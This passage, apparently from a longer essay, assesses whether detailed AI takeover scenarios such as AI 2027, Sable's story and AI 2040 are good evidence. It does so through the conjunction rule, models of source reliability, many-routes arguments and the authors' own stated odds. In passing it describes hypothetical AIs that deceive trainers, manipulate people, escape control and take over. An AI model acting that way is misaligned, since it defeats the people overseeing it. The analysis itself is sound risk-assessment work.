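These inputs are only illustrations, but the last column matters whatever the exact numbers. The reader would learn more from a failed search than from a successful one, because good stories are common whether the danger is serious or small, and failures are rare if it is serious. But writers seldom publish their failed attempts. If an author in the first row makes five independent attempts and publishes the best, the chance of at least one good story is 99% even when the danger is small, and the reader should raise their probability of serious danger only from 10% to 10.1%.

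Barnett and colleagues give an example of a story that fails this test completely. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be acting out of generosity or plotting to poison everyone. Anybody can write the poisoning story about any plate of cookies, so its existence is no evidence about this plate. They compare this story to the claim that today's friendly AI systems may be hiding hostile motives.

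Sable's story also does poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the book's website, that they chose the setup partly because it was easy to write. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would strain a reader's belief, and they call their own version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". If authors can choose a setting for convenience and leave out whatever would sound odd, they could probably have written a convincing story even if the danger were small.

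They suggest a better test on the same page. They ask unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed account of how everything goes, and report that the optimistic accounts tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. If good stories of success were much harder to write than good stories of takeover, that would be evidence for takeover. But they judge what is unrealistic by the arguments in their fourth and sixth chapters. A reader who rejects those arguments will find an optimistic story easy to write, so the exercise shows where the two sides disagree but doesn't settle who is right.

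A story is also better evidence when its author can't control all of it. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project mentions its tabletop exercises, in which each participant follows the incentives of an assigned role. A player acting for a government has no reason to make a mistake just to advance the plot. If such games often end in takeover, that should count as stronger evidence than a single author's story with the same plot, though the result still depends on how capable the game assumes the AI to be.

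Detailed stories are most useful as evidence against claims that something is impossible. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that someone who can work out a strategy for an AI to deceive its trainers has reason to worry about future models, even if no current model could carry it out. One workable strategy is a strong reply to a person who says an AI could never do this, provided that experts have looked for a flaw and not found one. It is much less useful for deciding whether the probability is 1% or 50%.

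### Whether detail shows that an author is informed

Outside the laboratory, people usually hear claims from someone, and they judge the speaker as well as the claim. A witness who recalls the colour of the getaway car and the shop it stopped beside may seem better informed than one who says only that there was a robbery. In 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann defended the conjunction fallacy with a model based on this idea. Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, explain the model and describe the first experiment to test it.

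In the model, a source is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source reports a claim exactly when it is true. An unreliable source ignores the truth and reports each claim with probability a, which Jarvstad and Hahn set at 0.5. Call the prior probability of an unlikely claim u, that of a likely claim l, and the prior chance that the source is reliable r. If the two claims are independent, then

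P(unlikely claim, given a report of it) = u(r + a(1 − r)) / (ur + a(1 − r))

P(both claims, given a report of both) = lu(r + a²(1 − r)) / (lur + a²(1 − r))

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the mayor took a bribe and a 90% chance that the mayor was at the town hall on Monday. One stranger says that the mayor took a bribe. Another says the same and adds that the mayor was at the town hall on Monday. Before hearing them, the listener gives each stranger a 50% chance of being reliable.

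| What the source reports | Chance that the source is reliable | Chance that the whole report is true |
|---|---|---|
| The bribe | 17% | 25% |
| The bribe and the town hall | 26% | 33% |

The surprising accusation lowers the listener's trust in both strangers, but less so for the second, who also says something that fits what the listener already believes. This difference in trust outweighs the added chance of error from the extra claim, so the listener is right to believe the second stranger's longer report more than the first stranger's shorter one.

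This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the two figures are based on different evidence. After hearing the second stranger, the listener should give the bribe alone a probability of 34%, slightly above the 33% for both claims together. As with the Poland study, this defence applies only to comparisons between two listeners or two speakers.

Experiments have given little support to the idea that people commit the fallacy for this reason. Jarvstad and Hahn gave 60 Cardiff undergraduates a version of Tversky and Kahneman's problem about Bill, who sounds like an accountant and not at all like a jazz player. The model predicts more errors when the description includes a second likely detail, and fewer when it includes a second unlikely one. The error rate was 60% with one likely and one unlikely detail, 60% with an extra likely detail, and 45% with an extra unlikely one, but none of these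 differences was significant. The test was weak, because each group had only 20 people and the students didn't rate the "extra likely" detail as clearly more likely than not.

*Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2011) reports three later experiments, whose results were less favorable to the model. People did judge how reliable a source was from how likely its statements seemed, much as the model says. But adding statements again didn't change the error rate as predicted, and neither did telling people that a source was reliable.

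The model could still be good advice even if it describes people badly, but its first assumption is a problem for accounts of the future. A witness to a robbery may have seen the car, but nobody has seen 2030, so no author can be a source who reports a future event if and only if it is going to happen. Detail can show that an author understands how AI companies train and store their models, which is a reason to take their opinion on those subjects more seriously. It is little evidence that they understand Chinese politics or biological weapons, as Clymer admitted about the weapons in his own story.

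The model also assumes that unreliable sources choose what to say at random, whereas storytellers choose details that sound plausible. Suppose an unreliable source would include the likely detail 95% of the time instead of half the time. Then the listener should give the longer report a probability of 23%, below the 25% for the bribe alone. Trust in the source also falls slightly, from 17% to 16%. A plausible detail suggests that the source is informed only if an uninformed source would have struggled to come up with it.

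### Many routes

Sotala responded to the conjunction rule by no longer relying on one story. He agreed with critics that the usual scenario, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, contains many burdensome details. But he argued that a disaster could happen through A or B or C, so the improbability of A matters much less.

He divides the possibilities by how an AI becomes capable, how it comes to act freely, how large an advantage it gains and how many AIs are involved. An AI might get free by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness, or its owners might release it for profit, out of desperation, or because they trust it. Taking one option from each list gives 324 combinations. That count leaves out differences in how strong an AI has to be before it turns on people.

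This answers some objections. Even if engineers could keep an AI locked in a secure computer, its owners might let it out because their competitors had done the same. Sotala also argues that an AI wouldn't need to be superhuman at everything, since enough skill at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people might be sufficient.

But a reader can't simply add up the chances of these combinations. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) notes that an AI's routes to a decisive advantage can occur together. An AI that gained power gradually might later find a way to make itself far more powerful, so the sum would count some futures twice.

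Shared conditions cause a bigger problem. Consider ten routes to takeover with a 5% chance each.

| How the routes are related | Chance of each route | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are independent | 5% | 40% |
| All need a condition with a 10% chance, and each then has a 50% chance independently of the others | 5% | 10% |

In the second row, the condition might be that someone builds an AI that is both hostile and strong enough to win. If so, takeover is almost certain, because at least one of ten routes with even chances will nearly always succeed. But however many routes a writer adds, the total probability of takeover can't exceed 10%, the probability of the condition itself. A reader can therefore use the many-routes reply to dismiss doubts about how an AI would escape, but not doubts about the shared condition.

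Sotala's list also covers catastrophes other than takeover, if they kill at least ten million people. In one of his four examples, several weak AIs attack early for fear that a rival will get ahead of them, and do terrible damage before people contain them. Humans would still be in charge afterwards, so this example adds to the probability of a takeover only if the turmoil leads to one.

Soares made a much stronger version of the argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022). He wrote that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that survival requires three things: the world has to be in a state where somebody can use AI to make things safe, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI has to behave well internally. Each of these has further requirements. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above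 90%.

The conjunction rule now weakens the optimists' case, but the warning about conditional probabilities applies here too. If survival needs three things that each have a 30% chance, its probability is 2.7% when they are independent and 30% when they always succeed or fail together. Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated and that the true chance is higher than the product. He thinks the common factor is how competently humanity handles such problems, and he judges that competence to be low, citing the US government's response to COVID-19. He says his whole case would fail if people rapidly became much more competent about AI than they seem to be about everything else.

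A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list omitted one premise, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied with reasons to believe it. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, which took about 72 hours of playing against itself to surpass some 2,500 years of human thinking about Go. He called this a strong hint about science and engineering, but not proof. That seems right, since a Go program can play millions of games without waiting for an experiment to finish. Still, the many-routes reply depends on this kind of evidence, which can't come from a takeover story.

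Readers can also easily lose track of which part of an argument has many routes. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the word "disjunctive" to the claim that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, because any one of several advantages, such as speed, might be enough. That strengthens this premise but not the separate premise that such an AI would want to get rid of people. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* sensibly notes that both kinds of model are simplifications, since a disaster could need either two conditions together or a third on its own. For example, a disaster might happen if an AI is both hostile and able to escape, or if people hand over control.

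### A predictable end

Yudkowsky and Soares have another reply, which doesn't require adding up the probabilities of different routes. The introduction to their book separates "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". It is hard to predict which numbers a lottery will draw, but easy to predict that a particular ticket will lose. Similarly, nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will be after ten minutes in hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* picks out this passage as one of the book's best.

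The principle is sound, and it explains how they can call the story of Sable improbable while remaining confident about the outcome. But the two everyday predictions are easy because of knowledge that doesn't come from stories. People know how many combinations the lottery allows, and they know from physics and experience that ice cubes melt. Without that knowledge, a vivid account of one ice cube melting wouldn't make the outcome predictable, since anybody could write an equally vivid account of one ticket winning.

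To make AI takeover an easy call, Yudkowsky and Soares must show that almost every path to superhuman AI produces systems with goals that conflict with ours, that those systems would win, and that people wouldn't stop or correct them in time. They say their case depends on the arguments in Part I of the book. More stories wouldn't be enough, as the three alternative openings on their website illustrate. One begins with a breakthrough in how AIs learn. In another, progress stalls for years before a new algorithm arrives. In the third, AI improves gradually until it could push humanity aside if it tried. The timing and technology differ, but in all three the AIs end up powerful and unaligned, which is the part that critics dispute.

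Critics particularly doubt that people would fail to correct the problem in time. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish sharply between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs strong enough to do it, and argue that safety methods tested on the first kind may fail on the second. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp division. Barnett and colleagues compare the likely middle ground to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't take over the world. If AI spends years in that middle ground, people will have many chances to notice trouble and respond, and those extra turning points make the future harder to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case if the middle ground lasts only weeks.

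Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten stories, or a hundred, might be even more convincing than one. By the test described earlier, a hundred stories from the two of them would add little, because the stories would share the same assumptions. But if the hundred stories came from writers who disagreed about AI and each started from a situation they hadn't chosen, and nearly all the stories ended in takeover despite the writers' best efforts to avoid it, that ending would start to look predictable.

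### Stories as tests of plans

Failing to write a plausible story is informative about plans as well as dangers, and testing plans this way may be the best use of detailed scenarios. The AI Futures Project recommends a method it calls scenario scrutiny, in which anyone with a proposal for handling advanced AI tries to write a plausible scenario where the proposal makes the world better. At every point, the writer asks what happens next and whether each party is acting in its own interest. If they can't write such a scenario, something is probably wrong with the proposal.

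The group found a gap in its own work this way. It was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that can outperform the best human programmers. While working out the dated sequence of events, the writers noticed a problem they had missed when their proposal was only that the two countries should agree to pause. A solid agreement would need ways for each country to verify what the other was doing, and much of this technology didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and they also changed their real policy priorities.

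A second example is the slogan of "beating China" to human-level AI. The project quotes Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese computers, sell China the technology, or grow fast for a year until China caught up. The slogan is compatible with all of these, but someone writing a scenario has to choose one. Laws that make AI companies liable for harm raise a similar difficulty. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using an AI it doesn't trust while a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the prospect of a lawsuit doesn't obviously help. The project accepts that someone more worried about criminals misusing AI could reasonably prefer a different scenario, in which liability matters more.

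Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The project compares a scenario to the blueprints that a construction firm submits with a bid, which help a client reject bad plans but aren't enough to justify awarding the contract. An author can also fill a gap in the story too easily. Writing in a verification programme doesn't show that engineers could build the technology in time, but readers may feel that the problem has been solved.

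In the comments, one reader objected that national leaders often act from ego or whim, so checking a plan against their incentives could mislead. The AI Futures Project replied that the check is a sanity test. If a plan works only when a president behaves irrationally, its author should say so and argue that the president will. Another commenter thought that many scenarios fail because nobody in them has the authority to order or enforce a pause. It is worth checking whether anyone in a plan has that authority.

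The same questions apply to the AI's plan. A writer who asks what happens after Sable releases a plague has to explain who keeps the power stations running. A sceptic who says that people would switch the AI off has to explain who would notice the danger, who would give the order, and what the AI's owners would lose by obeying. If either can't continue, they should change their mind a little.

Detailed scenarios can still bias the people who write them. The AI Futures Project admits that writing a scenario in painstaking detail can lead its authors to overestimate its likelihood, and cites the simulation heuristic. It also concedes that readers can't tell from a narrative which parts its authors are sure about, since it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It calls anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk. Brookings' *Rise of the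 futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more likely to anchor on a first estimate when they use a single scenario.

Using several scenarios helps here, as long as they require different things of a good plan. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from GO-Science, the British government's science office, gives policymakers five futures to test their ideas against. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that policymakers can add a policy and ask what would change.

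A measure that prevents one disaster can make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted companies. Someone who has tested their plans only against Sable will probably like this, because it leaves fewer copies to steal and fewer careless users. The same restriction looks much more dangerous in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where a small committee controls an obedient superintelligence.

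## What probabilities the scenario writers state

Readers can check their reaction to a takeover story against the author's own probability estimate. If someone finishes a story 80% sure that its ending will happen and then learns that the author gave that ending 20%, the story has probably made them more confident than the author is. Most writers of these stories explain how seriously they mean them, but the explanation may be in a footnote, an appendix or a post published months later.

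### The hedges in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" about what that might look like. Later in the foreword, they describe it as one of many possible futures and say they are aiming for predictive accuracy, not making recommendations. They also call their task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

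These descriptions are compatible, but a reader who remembers only "best guess" and "predictive accuracy" will put more trust in the details than one who also remembers the rest.

The most specific warning was in the first footnote, where Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their median date for AGI was somewhat later than the scenario's, and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. The mode is the single most likely date, and the median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived.

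The most likely year for AGI to arrive and the median forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 23%, and the median is the end of 2029.

On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a paragraph to the foreword saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". The PDF edition has a different foreword, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that "much of this is guesswork" but don't mention that their medians were later than 2027.

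In a box at the end of the scenario's 2026 section, Kokotajlo and colleagues also write that their forecast becomes much less certain from then on, because AI starts to speed up AI research and they can no longer rely on extending existing trends. During 2027, the scenario's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. They call this pace roughly their median guess, but think it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, so that year of progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

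The AI Futures Project hedges again on its *About Us* page. The team starts its tabletop exercises in April 2027 because it is the last period in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then China has stolen an AI model, but OpenBrain hasn't yet built the AI that works against the company. All the events that make *AI 2027* a takeover story happen after that period.

### The authors' dates and odds

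The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post, has the most complete record of the authors' dates. When AI 2027 was published, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. The "somewhat longer" in the foreword therefore meant one to four years longer.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the rest of the team, himself included, had medians roughly in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a 20% chance that events move at least that fast. Lifland has described it similarly. Someone who shares this view should give takeover on the scenario's schedule a probability of at most about 20%, even if they are certain that such fast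 progress would end in takeover.

The team chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Alexander said they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, "and because it would be annoying to change". In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that moving the events by a year would have taken a lot of work. Detail can evidently make a forecast hard to update, because many events in the story depend on the date.

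Lifland has also defended the choice on its merits. The scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise, and Lifland thinks a modal year is a fair choice if it lies roughly between the author's 15th and 85th percentiles and the author is open about it. That seems reasonable, since a danger with a one-in-five chance of arriving early is worth describing. The claim of openness is weaker, because the explanation was originally in a footnote.

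The team was much less explicit about the probability of takeover. The foreword, the launch post and the January 2026 history of their forecasts all discuss dates, but none gives a figure for takeover. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), a brief summary of the project, attributes a 70% probability of a catastrophic outcome to the team. This is weak, secondhand evidence of what the five authors believed, and "catastrophic outcome" might also include the slowdown ending, where humans stay in charge.

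In the story, the AI comes to value knowledge, resources and other things useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland told AXRP that he recalled the team giving this outcome a probability of maybe 10% or 20%, because any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right. The exact story can't be more probable than that, though takeover in general could be.

The authors' dates also limit what a reader can conclude about the near future. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the researcher Max Harms, writing for himself rather than the institute, summarized the forecast as a strong chance that all humans will be effectively dead within six years. That summary could fit Kokotajlo's median. It fits Lifland's less well, because he thought AGI would probably not arrive by mid-2030, when humans die in the race ending.

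### Two endings without odds

Lifland told AXRP that the team added the slowdown ending to the race ending, in which the AI kills everyone, to show what success might look like and which decisions would matter. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

AI 2027 has a race ending and a slowdown ending and gives no odds for either. Its authors considered the race ending more likely, but a reader may assume that the chances are about even. The plot encourages this assumption, because the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes six to four to continue in the race ending and six to four to slow down in the slowdown ending. Adding a rough probability to each ending would have prevented the misunderstanding.

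The slowdown ending was also harder to write, because the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. Lifland recalled that they first tried a version in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months, but couldn't find realistic politics that would allow the delay. The version they published relies on more luck than they would have liked. Harms called the race ending the only realistic path, because the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

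As with the optimistic stories discussed in the previous section, this difficulty supports the authors' pessimism only for readers who share their assumptions.

### What the estimates rested on

While working on the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimated when AGI would arrive, so readers can check whether they came to expect it sooner as they wrote.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
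|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |

Kokotajlo had expected AGI by about 2027 since late 2022, so the story can't have given him that belief. His forecast moved slightly later as the work went on, while Lifland's moved seven years earlier. Lifland wrote most of the first draft when his own median was more than a decade later than the story's date, so someone can evidently write a detailed scenario without believing its schedule.

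Lifland gives several reasons for his change of mind. In mid-2024 he was spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. Later that year, early versions of the team's forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI systems did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. He doesn't mention the story as a cause, though it could have influenced him without his noticing. Two people who moved in opposite directions are too little evidence to tell whether writing scenarios biases their authors.

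The published timelines model relied heavily on data from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. METR defines a coding task's length as the hours of skilled human work it takes, and estimates the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Lifland and his colleagues projected how this length would grow and asked what length AI would have to reach to fully automate coding. They considered exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time, and faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland thought faster growth made more sense but wasn't sure the data supported it, so he gave exponential and faster growth weights of 45% each and slower growth 10%.

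Two versions of the model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that codes better than the best humans. Lifland's median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being wrong. He added a year to get his median for AGI. A reader can accept or reject these arguments without deciding whether China will steal an AI model or an employee will leak a memo.

The scenario is only partly the output of these models. Lifland told AXRP that the team used its projections of computing power directly in the story, but wrote its forecasts of timelines and of the speed of later progress mainly to explain its reasoning. One critic complained that pages of statistics made guesswork look like solid science. Lifland agreed that the forecasts involved a lot of guesswork and that their summaries should have had stronger disclaimers, but he still thought the forecasts were among the best available.

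Even a perfect timelines model would predict only when AGI arrives, so someone who accepts 2027 as a plausible date still needs a separate reason to expect a hostile AI. To choose the AI's goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and put the one it thought most likely into the story.

### Choosing the likeliest next step

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time. They started with the months up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, one of the authors says that for the race ending they chose the continuation that seemed most plausible at each step.

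Harms objected that this method makes a story too fast, and he called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He compared the problem to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine each stage going normally. In the real world, unexpected things happen, such as tariffs on computer chips, a war, or a chief executive turning out to be a criminal. Some surprises would speed up AI, but Harms argued that they can't speed it up as much as others can slow it down.

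Suppose AI must pass through four stages before it can take over. Each stage takes 3 months with probability 0.6 or 12 months with probability 0.4, independently of the others. An author who always picks the more likely option will write a story in which each stage takes 3 months and the whole process takes 12 months.

| Slow stages | Total time | Number of possible stories | Probability of each story | Probability of this total |
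|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 21 months | 4 | 8.6% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 30 months | 6 | 5.8% | 34.6% |
| 3 | 39 months | 4 | 3.8% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 48 months | 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The 12-month story is more likely than any other single story, but it has only a 13% chance of coming true. The median total is 30 months, so the author made the best choice at every step and still forecast the date poorly.

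The most likely story doesn't give the most likely date. The most likely totals in the table are 21 and 30 months, because several different stories lead to each of them. So the most plausible story may not end in the modal year. Kokotajlo and colleagues needed separate grounds for calling 2027 their modal year, and their forecasts provided some.

The example exaggerates the problem if the stages are linked, as Lifland expects. If AI learned to automate coding sooner than expected, that would suggest progress needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than people thought, so the later stages would probably be quick too. If all four stages were always fast together or slow together, the 12-month story would have a 60% chance and would also be the median. The truth is presumably somewhere between that extreme and fully independent stages.

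The method also can't explain why the team chose 2027, since that year came from Kokotajlo's overall estimate before anyone had worked out the steps. Harms's objection better explains why so little goes wrong in the scenario before that year.

Lifland accepts much of this. He told AXRP that writing down the most likely event at each point would be "a bit degenerate". If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but it has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years. The team tried to avoid a story in which too little happens, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events. But he said critics can then point to each strange event and call it very unlikely.

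An author who wanted a typical story could pick the outcome of each stage at random, using the right odds. In the four-stage example, 87% of the stories written this way would include at least one slow stage. A story that goes fast, slow, slow, fast is less than half as probable as the all-fast one, but its total of 30 months is a much better guide to when the process will end. A story's probability is therefore a poor measure of how useful it is as a forecast, and critics who object to every improbable detail may push authors towards stories that run too smoothly.

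### Stories that claim less

Other writers claim less for their takeover stories. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a hypothetical scenario in which companies keep training away the bad behavior they can see, until AI systems throughout the economy are able to defeat humanity. He states the conjunction rule in plain language before the scenario begins, warning that he has made the story concrete so that readers can picture it, and that its details are therefore very unlikely to match the future.

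Karnofsky also tells readers that the piece is for visualizing possibilities and that his arguments are in the rest of the series. He assumes that powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's and that people make few preparations for it. The ending depends on these assumptions, so someone who expects people to prepare could find the story entirely convincing and still think takeover unlikely. He notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%, so the story would be compatible with nearly any view.

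Clymer calls his story his worst nightmare, not a prediction. He writes that he doesn't expect AI to advance as fast or be as hard to control as it is in the story, though he finds such futures disturbingly plausible. The story is therefore an unusually bad case by his own account, and a poor guide to how an average future would go. People can still use it to find weak points in their defenses, as engineers do when they test a bridge against the worst storm they think plausible.

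The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for high-quality alternatives to *AI 2027* and named Clymer's story as an example of what would qualify. A reader who found it there might easily mistake this nightmare scenario for a rival forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable's story only as an illustration, but they are confident that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, as happens at the end of the story. Soares put the probability of ruin at more than 90% three years before their book appeared, so his estimate can't depend on the story.

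A reader who becomes more worried because Sable's plan seems clever has therefore been persuaded by something the authors' own case doesn't need.

### *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, released a scenario called *AI 2040*. It describes Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and considers it plausible enough to be worth aiming for.

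In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls the scenario a wish list. America makes only good choices, "by narrative fiat", while every other country acts in its own interests, which includes trying to cheat. It therefore makes no sense to object that real American presidents are less wise, but critics can fairly ask whether China would sign, or whether inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips, as the team estimates.

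*AI 2040* also forecasts that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. If that date is wrong by 20 years, the case for an urgent agreement is much weaker, even though *AI 2040* doesn't present the plan itself as a prediction.

Detail may make hopeful stories seem too likely as well. Suppose the plan needs American resolve, Chinese agreement and working inspections, and each has an even chance given the ones before it. The chance of all three is then 12.5%. A reader who has followed the plan year by year to 2040 may think it much more likely, and so worry too little about takeover. One commenter on the announcement praised the detail but doubted the plan's assumption that political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028.

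The scenario partly guards against this by outlining other plans. According to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, these include sabotaging China's AI projects, giving up some of America's lead to improve safety, racing at full speed and stopping indefinitely. But readers will probably find it easier to imagine a plan they follow through 13 years of the story than one they see only in outline.

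### Titles, dates and confident narration

A clear statement of uncertainty can still have less effect on readers than a scenario's title. *AI 2027* has a year in its name and tells its story in the present tense under dated headings. When China steals OpenBrain's model, a box describes how the thieves split it into 25 pieces of about 100 gigabytes and get each one out of the data center in under five minutes. This detail was worked out to show that such a theft was feasible, but people don't usually expect the dates in such a precise account to be uncertain by years.

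In April 2025, Harms expected people to look back on the scenario and decide that it had been too fast. He wished the authors had warned them of this more visibly instead of leaving it "tucked away" in places such as the first footnote.

The AI Futures Project replied to such complaints in its January 2026 post, pointing out that it had stressed its uncertainty several times in the original scenario and was never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. It also admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. Lifland went further and wrote that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer or taken the time to move the story to a later year. He explained that they had expected far fewer readers and had put most of their effort into attracting more. He was also reluctant to add disclaimers because some people might then dismiss the forecast as useless.

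That last concern is legitimate, since a warning that nobody takes seriously doesn't help anyone. But the team could have stated its medians without making the forecast sound useless. "Our medians range from 2028 to the early 2030s" is still alarming and would have fitted in the first paragraph. Alexander did something similar in the subtitle of his launch post, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

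Clymer's title, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, is hedged with "might", but "2 years" is probably easier to remember. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date, so it can't mislead anyone about timing. Its title claims, almost without hedging, that everyone would die if someone built superhuman AI, and its authors mean it. A note that Sable's story is only one possibility doesn't soften that claim and isn't meant to.

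The date in *AI 2040* is the easiest to misread. *AI 2040* is a plan, but the same team used the same form of title a year earlier for a forecast, *AI 2027*, so someone who sees only the titles could reasonably conclude that the team now expects superintelligence 13 years later than it used to. Even within the plan, 2040 is partly a storytelling choice. Alexander writes that the AIs begin their final leap to superintelligence soon after the handover that year "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs advised waiting until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should wait.

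## How detailed AI scenarios have fared

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He and his colleagues later used the same step-by-step method for *AI 2027*. People can now check both stories against events. The period covered by the first is almost over, and *AI 2027* has reached the point after which it says its forecast becomes much less certain.

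### The 2021 story

Early in 2025, a volunteer graded 35 claims from the first three years of *What 2026 Looks Like*.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The marks are rough because the volunteer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland. The volunteer also rated how hard each claim had been to foresee, and all the claims marked wrong had gone beyond what experts generally believed in 2021.

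Collier (2026) went through the whole story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had foreseen chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, systems in which several AIs check one another's work, and useful AI assistants in 2026. He had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. His biggest miss was predicting that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet until liberals and conservatives used separate technology. Some of his errors were on the cautious side, such as his prediction that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots in 2026, when the real number is far higher.

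Kokotajlo correctly predicted that capable AI agents would arrive in 2025, but was wrong about how. In his story, companies train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, whereas real companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. The forecast of agents by 2025 was correct until he added that they would come through games. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side, since training AI on video games is expensive and would bring in little revenue.

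In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI to beat humans at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened earlier, in late 2022. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

A single successful story is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fair test of the method would also include the forgotten stories that failed. Kokotajlo's success was probably not pure luck, because he worked out the obvious next uses of language models and extended existing trends. But he told Collier he felt he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years, and that *AI 2027* may be harder to get right because it contains more technological transitions.

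### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains more numbers, so it is easier to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what happened. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, and that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising that figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

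| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
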